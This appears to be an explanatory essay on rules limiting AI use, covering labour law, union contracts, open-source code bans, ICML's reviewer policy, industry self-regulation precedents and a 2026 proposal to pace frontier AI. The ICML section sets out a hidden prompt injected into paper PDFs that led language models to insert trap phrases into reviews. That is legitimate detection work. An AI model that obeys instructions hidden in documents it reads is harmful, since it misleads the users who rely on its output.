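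Conscience is harder to rely on as a reason for refusing AI. Under the Civil Rights Act, employers with at least 15 staff must accommodate a sincere religious belief unless doing so would cause them undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that this hardship must be a substantial burden on the business, which made it harder for employers to refuse. A moral conviction can count if it plays the same part in a person's life as a religion, but a political or economic opinion doesn't, so someone who refuses AI because they expect it to cause unemployment would probably lose. Disability law may help other workers, such as a blind worker whose screen-reading software doesn't work with the required tool.

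Workers who object together have more protection than one who refuses alone, because federal labour law covers joint action over working conditions. Call-centre staff could complain as a group that an AI system makes their work harder, or go on strike over it. But the law generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work and refuse only part of the job, as those who limit their use of AI usually do.

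European workers have some protection against dismissal but no general right to refuse to use AI. The EU's AI Act leaves employers to decide how ordinary chatbots are used at work. In Britain, an employee who has worked for an employer long enough can challenge an unfair dismissal, and a tribunal will consider whether the employer acted reasonably. An employer that offered no training, or ignored a well-founded worry about accuracy, would find its decision harder to defend. British equality law also protects serious philosophical beliefs. An appeal tribunal accepted in 2009 that a belief about climate change could qualify, and a similar argument about AI is possible.

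German law gives conscience more weight. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of doctors at a drug company who refused to work on an anti-nausea medicine because it might help soldiers keep fighting in a nuclear war. The court held that employers must take such objections of conscience into account when they assign work. An employer may still dismiss an objector if it has no other work for them, and an office worker whose employer has put AI into every task could easily be in that position.

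## Can organisations that use AI set limits and enforce them?

A worker who is the only one avoiding AI may look slow beside colleagues who use it, but a rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. Suppose two reporters at a newspaper can each write four stories a week unaided, or six with AI. If the newspaper forbids AI-written text, both write four and neither falls behind.

One of the paper's reporters may then use AI secretly and take the credit for six stories, and a rival paper that allows AI may publish more with the same staff. Unions, software projects, publishers and companies have all made similar rules, and the success of those rules depends largely on how they handle secret use and outside competition.

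### Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, won its first AI terms in 2023, after a strike that lasted 148 days, according to Rutgers SMLR, a university school of labour relations. The guild explains in *Know Your Rights* (2026) that the contract lets a writer use AI if the studio agrees, but doesn't let the studio require it. The studio must also tell a writer if any material it gives them came from AI.

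The most important term is that AI-generated text doesn't count as a script under the contract, so a studio can't generate a first draft and then pay a writer only to revise it. If a writer earns $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite, a studio could otherwise save $60,000 by having AI produce the first draft. Under this term it must pay the full $100,000, so it has much less reason to use AI for first drafts.

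The guild kept all these terms in the contract that began on 2 May 2026, which about 90 per cent of voting members approved. The main addition covers studios that license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. According to the WGA's summary, they must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss payment for the writers. The studios refused to set a payment in advance. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reported, citing people who knew about the talks, that no studio was about to make such a licensing deal, partly because Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently ended.

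The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* noted that the summary of the contract contained fairly little about AI. The guild had put its health fund first and secured at least $321 million for it. That was a reasonable choice for a union whose fund was running out of money, but the contract lasts until May 2030, a year longer than usual, and AI may change a great deal by then.

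The contract binds only the studios that signed it, so it doesn't cover a producer abroad or an independent film-maker who writes with AI. Other Hollywood unions have partly addressed this within the industry. Their 2026 agreements also expanded the requirements for notice and consent, according to the employment law firm Jackson Lewis. Secret use is harder to deal with. The guild asks members to report AI-generated material that studios give them, but a writer who secretly uses AI has no reason to report doing so, and there are no reliable figures on how many writers do this.

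### Newsrooms and journals

Journalists at Politico have shown that a union can enforce contract terms on the use of AI. Under their agreement, Politico must give 60 days' notice and negotiate before it introduces AI tools that would substantially change people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses to gather news must meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight, according to Talking Biz News.

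Politico introduced two AI products without following these rules. One wrote live summaries of political events, and the other produced reports for paying subscribers. The union complained in August 2024. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that both uses had broken the contract, and in 2026 Politico agreed to drop them, according to the NewsGuild, the journalists' national union.

Without the contract, Politico could have ignored or changed its ethical standards, and the staff could not have taken the company to someone with the power to rule against it. But the ruling took 15 months, which is a long time in AI. The breach was also unusually easy to prove because Politico had published the results. The same contract would be much harder to apply to a reporter who asked a chatbot to draft a few paragraphs at home.

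Academic publishers have mostly moved from bans to disclosure. In January 2023 the journal *Science* banned text from ChatGPT and similar tools. That November it began to allow such text if authors explained how they had used AI, but it kept tighter limits on AI-generated images. Other publishers and editors' associations had by then settled on disclosure, so the change brought *Science* into line with them.

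### Bans on AI-written code

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, which volunteers known as maintainers review. AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing a proposal, but not of reviewing one. Robles and German (2026) point out in *You can contribute if you* that the effort of writing a change used to filter out people who weren't serious. It was also a sign to maintainers that a newcomer might be worth helping, even if their first attempt was poor.

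Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, adopted one of the best-known bans. Its council voted on 14 April 2024 to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) gives three reasons:

- AI-generated code might infringe copyright, or weaken Gentoo's own claim to it.
- AI produces plausible nonsense that volunteers would have to find and correct.
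- AI companies train their models on other people's work without permission, use large amounts of energy and water, and have harmed workers.

NetBSD, another operating system project, added its own rule a month later. The project presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", meaning that its licence may be unsound, and developers need written approval from the project's leaders before they add any. NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) shows that the project put this rule beside its existing one about code copied from someone else.

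Gentoo appears to have kept its ban unchanged, but the ban applies only to work on Gentoo itself. The project still distributes software that other people wrote with AI, because an operating system that refused all such software would soon have little to offer. Volunteers can therefore follow the ban without depriving Gentoo of outside software, but the ban does little to reduce the amount of AI-written code that Gentoo's users run.

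Bans on AI-written code are uncommon. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that 14.9 per cent forbade AI-written code, while 83.3 per cent allowed or encouraged it, usually on conditions. About two-thirds required a person to be closely involved, for example by testing the code and being able to explain it. Projects were stricter about discussions and comments, where about 28 per cent banned AI, twice as many as allowed it.

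The researchers found an AI policy in only 245 of those 2,000 projects, or 12 per cent. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study, found that 78 per cent of 118 policies allowed AI. The later study put the figure at 83 per cent, but it covered more projects and classified their policies differently, so the rise doesn't prove that projects are becoming more permissive.

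Maintainers can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a piece of code, so they mostly punish bad work that looks AI-generated. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures. Almost half were closing a proposal with little or no review, and a fifth were banning the person who sent it. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, keeps a public list of people who have sent it poor AI-generated code and invites other projects to use it, which makes it harder for someone who breaks the rules to move to another project. A contributor who uses AI carefully and doesn't disclose it will probably escape all of these penalties.

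### Why some projects relax their bans

The QEMU project, whose software lets one computer imitate another, banned AI-generated code in June 2025. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and Berrangé argued in *docs* that nobody could credibly do so for AI-generated code while the law was unsettled.

Less than a year later, another maintainer, Bonzini (2026), proposed relaxing the ban in *docs/devel*. He argued that a total ban was easy to defend when AI-generated code was rarely usable, but had become harder to justify as the tools improved. Projects that accepted help from AI had also avoided serious legal trouble so far. Under his proposal, contributors could use AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement in advance. He chose these categories because QEMU could easily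 remove such code if it turned out to infringe copyright.

Peter Maydell, a fellow maintainer, asked why one maintainer should be able to make an exception for the whole project if the aim is to limit the damage from code that infringes copyright. He was least keen on AI-written documentation, because code has to run and pass tests, whereas only a human reader can catch a mistake in a manual. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI was very helpful to non-native English speakers like him. The maintainers were still discussing the proposal at the end of May 2026.

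A ban that rests on poor quality or legal doubt becomes harder to defend as models improve and no lawsuits appear. Gentoo's ban may last longer because it also rests on ethical objections, which better code doesn't resolve. Its council has said it would reconsider the ban for a tool that raised no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

Projects tighten and clarify their AI rules as well as relaxing them. Half of the 92 separate policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked had changed since they were created, more often to tighten quality checks or clarify disclosure than to restrict AI further. NetBox, a tool for managing computer networks, replaced its ban with instructions for AI agents. Two other changes barred AI from easy tasks that came with instructions, which projects often set aside for beginners to learn from.

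### How ICML caught reviewers who broke their word

The best evidence on compliance comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences for AI research, which asks researchers to review one another's papers. In 2026 it had two policies for reviewers. Policy A forbade any use of language models. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their review, but not to write it.

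Reviewers said which policy they wanted, and authors could insist that their papers be reviewed under Policy A. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* required any author who did so to be willing to follow Policy A as a reviewer too. This stopped people from demanding human reviews for themselves while giving others AI-assisted ones. The organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), stress in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that every reviewer under Policy A had either chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

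The organisers then set a trap:

1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that a person wouldn't see but a language model would read. It told the model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for each paper's two phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was simply mentioning it.

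The list contains about 14 billion pairs, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000. They didn't use ordinary AI detectors, which guess from style and can mistake a person's writing for a machine's.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews caught breaking Policy A | 795 (about 1% of all reviews) |
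| People who wrote those reviews | 506 |
| People caught in more than half of their reviews | 51 |
| People caught who were reviewing on behalf of a submitted paper | 398 |
| Papers rejected as a result | 497 (about 2% of submissions) |

ICML deleted all 795 reviews. It also removed the 51 worst offenders as reviewers and deleted everything they had written. Rejecting papers was a much heavier penalty. Every submission to ICML must come with a nominated reviewer, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that people who broke the policy on language models could have their own papers rejected, regardless of merit. The other 108 people weren't reviewing on behalf of a current submission, so ICML rejected no papers because of them.

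This penalty should deter people even if the chance of detection is small. Suppose AI saves a reviewer three hours, and a rejected paper means 100 hours of extra work for its author, who has to revise it and submit it elsewhere. Breaking the rule is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 3 per cent. Hundreds of people still broke it, even though the hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Many probably didn't know about the instructions or didn't expect ICML to act.

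The rate of cheating under Policy A was higher than 1 per cent, because that figure is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B. If half the reviews were under Policy A, the trap caught 2 per cent of that half. Most of the models that the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, but the trap caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and copied its answer without much editing. The results could mean that nearly everyone kept the rule, or that many people broke it without being caught.

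Research on reviewers elsewhere makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. AI Productivity reports that more than half of researchers in a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers said they had used AI in peer review. It also cites an estimate that AI produced 21 per cent of the reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026. But many of the researchers surveyed may have been allowed to use AI, and neither figure measures how people behave after promising not to use it.

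Some scientists objected to using hidden prompts to catch AI-written reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the researcher Atito calls hidden instructions a "poor mechanism" that blames reviewers for wider problems in peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it. The penalty was hard on co-authors, who lost a paper over something a colleague had done, perhaps without their knowledge. The reviewers had less reason to complain, since nobody had forced them to give up AI and a more permissive policy was available.

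The same trap will probably catch fewer people next time. ICLR has a rule that may be easier to keep. Authors and reviewers can use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result, and the conference rejects papers with heavy undisclosed AI use. ICLR still has to detect undisclosed use, but people willing to disclose their AI use have no need to cheat.

### Unauthorised use at work

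Most employers have no trap like ICML's and no penalty as severe, and their staff often ignore the rules. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted doing so in ways that broke company policy, such as putting confidential information into a public chatbot. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

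Only about 40 per cent of respondents said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Some of the people who broke the rules must therefore have broken general ones, such as those on confidentiality, perhaps without realising that these covered chatbots. The survey took place around the end of 2024, and many employers have since bought approved tools, which should have reduced some kinds of breach. But some people may not have admitted breaking the rules.

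A ban alone may not change much. In a 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers for the company Software AG, half used AI tools that their employer hadn't provided, and 46 per cent of that half said they would continue even if their employer banned the tools. Software AG sells products that help companies manage their technology, so it had an interest in an alarming result, but the workers gave ordinary reasons, such as saving time and making their jobs easier. An employer that bans AI without reducing the workload asks staff to give up those benefits and offers nothing in return.

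Secret use can also do more harm than open use. A hospital that knows its staff use a chatbot can choose one that protects patients' records, but it can't do that for a tool staff use secretly on their own phones. For confidential work, an approved tool with clear limits may protect people better than a total ban that many staff ignore.

### Can a limit attract customers?

A company that gives up AI for some task will find it easier to compete if customers prefer the result. Dove, the soap and cosmetics brand, pledged in April 2024 never to use AI-generated images in place of real women in its advertising. It had spent 20 years criticising unrealistic images of women, so the pledge suited its reputation. The pledge covers only images of women, and Dove's owner, Unilever, uses AI widely in other marketing, including to produce pictures of its products.

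Customers largely have to trust Dove to keep its pledge, because it is becoming difficult to tell a photograph of a woman from an AI-generated image. Not all competitors have followed Dove. The clothing chain H&M announced in 2025 that it would create digital copies of 30 models, with their consent, for use in its marketing. Dove pays for photographers and models that a rival could do without, and there is no public evidence that the pledge itself has increased its sales.

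Experiments show that people value things more if they believe a human made them. For *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings and randomly labelled some as human-made. People liked those paintings more, and thought them more beautiful, more profound and worth more money. Both groups contained the same kind of pictures, so the label must have made the difference.

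The preference for human-made work can disappear or reverse when the work isn't labelled. Porter and Machery found that readers couldn't reliably tell AI's poems from those of famous poets and tended to rate AI's more highly (*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, 2024). But readers rated a poem lower when told that AI had written it. A "human-made" label could therefore be worth money to a seller, but buyers may have no way to tell if it's false.

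Sales figures are less encouraging than ratings. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online market for stock images before and after it admitted AI-generated ones. The number of images for sale rose sharply, buyers purchased more, and the number of human-made images fell. This suggests that general sympathy for artists won't protect all of them. But people buying a picture for a website may care much less about who made it than people buying a painting or a novel, so the study doesn't rule out a market for human-made art.

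In software, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Hora and Robbes report that the file-sharing project copyparty forbids AI-written code and describes its program as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software". In the forum discussion *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, one user of the FreeBSD operating system was installing NetBSD in case FreeBSD didn't adopt a similar rule. These projects give their software away, so extra users don't directly bring in revenue, though some may become contributors.

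Books may be a better test. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark that authors can put on their books. Authors who use the mark may use AI for minor help such as checking spelling, but not to write the text. The guild relies mainly on authors' word, though it owns the mark and can take legal action against anyone who misuses it. An author who lied could also face a claim under consumer-protection law.

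## What has made self-regulation hold in other industries?

US nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the plants have become much more reliable. American chemical companies also promised to improve after a disaster, but for years they cut pollution more slowly than companies that had made no such promise. Much of the difference comes from who checked on the companies, what consequences a breach had, how many firms the rule had to cover and whether the government backed it.

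| | Who monitored | What a breach cost | How many firms | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical companies' Responsible Care, in its early years | Each company reported on itself | Almost nothing | Fewer than 200 members, with many companies outside | None for the programme itself |
| Nuclear operators' institute, INPO | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | Higher insurance premiums, embarrassment among peers and trouble with the regulator | Every US operator | Strong |
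| Asilomar limits on genetic research | Colleagues, then university committees | Reputation, then federal funding | A small community of laboratories | Strong from 1976 |
| Screening of DNA orders | Each company | Little beyond reputation | Most large suppliers, but not all | Mostly guidance |

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes of practice on preventing pollution, running plants safely and informing their neighbours. Each company reported on its own progress. When King and Lenox (2000) examined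 the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

King and Lenox used a public federal record to get figures on the toxic chemicals that about 3,600 plants released between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year. A plant that released 120 units when they expected 100 was 20 per cent dirtier than normal. They then compared how quickly members' and non-members' plants improved on this measure.

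Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme. Pollution fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined for the reputation and then made little effort to improve, since the programme would not expel them.

Members and non-members differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for these differences and estimated that, between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

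Yet the same two economists found in a companion paper that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The programme may therefore have worked best where companies already had a selfish reason to improve. AI developers may likewise do more to prevent embarrassing hacks than to prevent rare catastrophes.

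### What outside checks added

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, responded to criticism by making members hire independent auditors, and certification became compulsory in the mid-2000s. Later evidence is inconclusive about how much this helped. The council reports that members have cut hazardous releases by more than three-quarters since 1988, but that period includes more than 15 years before certification, when non-members' releases were falling too. Every member had to be certified, so certified members can only be compared with non-members, which may differ in other ways. The auditors also mainly check that a company has a proper system for managing its risks, and a company with such a system can still pollute more than its neighbours.

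An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives clearer evidence on monitoring. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal to keep their clients. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose some of 473 factories for a different system. A central fund paid these factories' auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned each auditor to a factory, and other inspectors rechecked some readings. Auditors under this system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

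Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory, so honest reports had consequences. Even so, the experiment suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor matters a great deal. Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies appoint their own auditors.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident physically harmed few people, if any, but every nuclear operator in the country faced new rules and public hostility. Within nine months the operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on it *Hostages of Each Other*, because one operator's mistake could ruin them all.

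INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years to grade it from 1 to 5. The team includes staff from other operators, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the operators' chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also charges more for a poorly graded plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can fine an operator or shut its plant. At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, INPO complained about poor management for years, but too little changed. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's leaders to their board, and the two most senior executives soon left. INPO's pressure and access to the plant had not been enough until the government acted.

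Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules over the same period. Neither caught the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the top of the reactor vessel.

INPO had an advantage that AI evaluators lack, because most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies with regulated prices. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a neighbouring utility, and it could share what it learned without helping a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers. An AI accident might bring new rules for every developer, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators, but a developer that slows down to prevent an accident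 can lose business immediately.

### The Asilomar limits on genetic research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. Scientists appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with an agreement to use more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and not to do the most dangerous ones.

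The voluntary pause had to last only until the conference, about seven months later. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose federal money, and universities had to set up committees to review the work. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approvals he needed. He lost federal grants and his post as division head.

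Asilomar is the most encouraging of these cases for people who want an AI slowdown, because rivals stopped without a law and before anyone had been hurt. But most of them were academics on public grants, and the first company built on the technique, Genentech, was founded only in 1976. Berg later said that a similar agreement would now be much harder to reach because so many scientists have commercial interests. The NIH also relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the experiments proved safer than feared, so obeying them soon became easier.

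### Voluntary screening by DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order could unwittingly help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check each customer and compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The US government published guidance in 2010 but didn't make screening compulsory.

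Screening takes skilled staff and can delay orders, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster. Eighty per cent coverage also protects less than it seems to, because a determined customer can look for a supplier in the other 20 per cent.

Outside tests showed that even companies that screened orders could miss a disguised one. With the FBI's approval, Edison, Toner and Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered altered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. In 2024 they reported that 36 had shipped the fragments. Nobody had routinely tested the industry in this way, and the failures led to no fines.

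The industry has done better at fixing technical flaws. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing the results, the team worked with suppliers and software makers on a fix. That kind of cooperation costs each company little and embarrasses nobody, but it doesn't make the remaining suppliers screen their orders.

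In 2024 the Biden administration tried to add state backing by telling federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump ordered a revision of that policy in May 2025. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, which lets them bypass suppliers for some orders. Downloadable AI models present a similar problem, since anyone with a copy can run it without going through a developer that has promised to be careful.

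### Amodei's plan and who supports it

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few firms, at least in the United States. Until 2026 it was closer to early Responsible Care on the other three conditions, because the companies mostly assessed themselves, breaking a safety promise did them little harm, and the federal government didn't enforce those promises.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a way to change this. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face hack also worried him. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about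 controlling dangerous ones, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which needn't happen in order:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

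According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models and could block both training runs and releases. Parekh (2026) describes this in *AI: Pacing 2.0* as close to a licence to train. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

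Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day. They want developers to share limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and to raise those limits only after proving that their safeguards work. But Parekh notes that the essay names no enforcer or waiting period. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The three leaders therefore agreed much more on the aim than on who should have the power to stop them.

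### What each part of the plan would supply

The evaluators would do the monitoring. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would check a company's training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. But a bank supervisor is backed by a government, while an evaluator invited by a company can only report what they find, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic. The company also chooses its evaluators, which is the weakness the Gujarat experiment exposed.

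Outsiders could easily check whether a company had kept to a 60-day waiting period, whereas it is a matter of opinion whether its controls are "robust". The waiting period wouldn't carry a penalty or bind rivals unless it became law. For now, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable.

Suppose a company would otherwise produce a new model every 180 days. If all work stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would make each cycle about 8 per cent longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it 33 to 50 per cent longer. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could continue working with the previous model.

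The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and says the wait may grow. He thinks only a law can make every company wait.

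If the government could block training, self-regulation of AI would have the kind of backing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave INPO, because the state could stop a company that ignored inspectors. The power would cover every developer in the country, including any that refused to join a pact. It would do little if officials were unwilling to use it, and it would be dangerous if they used it to punish a company they disliked. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms. Perhaps for this reason, Amodei wants a defined procedure that rules out arbitrary or secret decisions.

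None of this would bind a developer in China. Amodei thinks rival governments are most likely to accept a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, so the comparison probably makes verification look simpler than it would be.

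### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation to serve itself. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many firms adapting small models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 40 per cent at one earning $50 million.

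Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem by exempting small companies, and California's SB 53 already limits its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But an exempt company may still release a dangerous model that anyone can download and alter.

Sacks's charge has more force against a limit on the pace of development than against a safety test. A limit on everyone's pace tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed one. But Amodei's plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's training, which would be an odd request if he only wanted to keep out start-ups. According to Parekh, Amodei said in November that he preferred capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, because thresholds reward companies for making models safer.

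The plan has so far had more support from other AI companies than from Washington. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) said the September warnings met "political intransigence", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Rivals can often set a common safety standard under that rule, but a pact to slow down is legally riskier.

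Good motives may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, because the law doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

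In September, four paying users filed a proposed class action in federal court in California over the slowdown, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

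Companies that support the same idea in public haven't necessarily made an agreement, and Altman may have meant only that OpenAI could improve its own safety without permission. But a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so even a weak case may make companies wary of discussing schedules.

Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators had earlier tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary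 Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

A company can sincerely want both a law and an agreement, because either could make its rivals slow down too. An antitrust exemption would let every American developer join a pact, but that is only one of the missing conditions. The exemption wouldn't provide monitoring or penalties, and without government supervision the companies might use it to raise prices.

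In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether such agreements need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* case might prevent officials from weighing safety against competition at all.

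Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Getting a letter would be much quicker than passing a new law. But the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

### Self-regulation under a government supervisor

American securities brokers police themselves under government supervision. A broker that deals with the public must generally join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that its members fund. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or suspend them. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

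Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar body for AI. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a supervising agency. The body could require experts to attack a model in search of weaknesses before its release. Industry funding would let it offer market wages, which a government agency often can't. Safety staff from the laboratories could help write the rules.

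This would meet all four conditions within one country if membership were compulsory. It could also ease the antitrust problem, since courts have held that SEC supervision can shield some conduct in the securities industry from antitrust claims. But Congress would have to create the body, and foreign developers could remain outside it.

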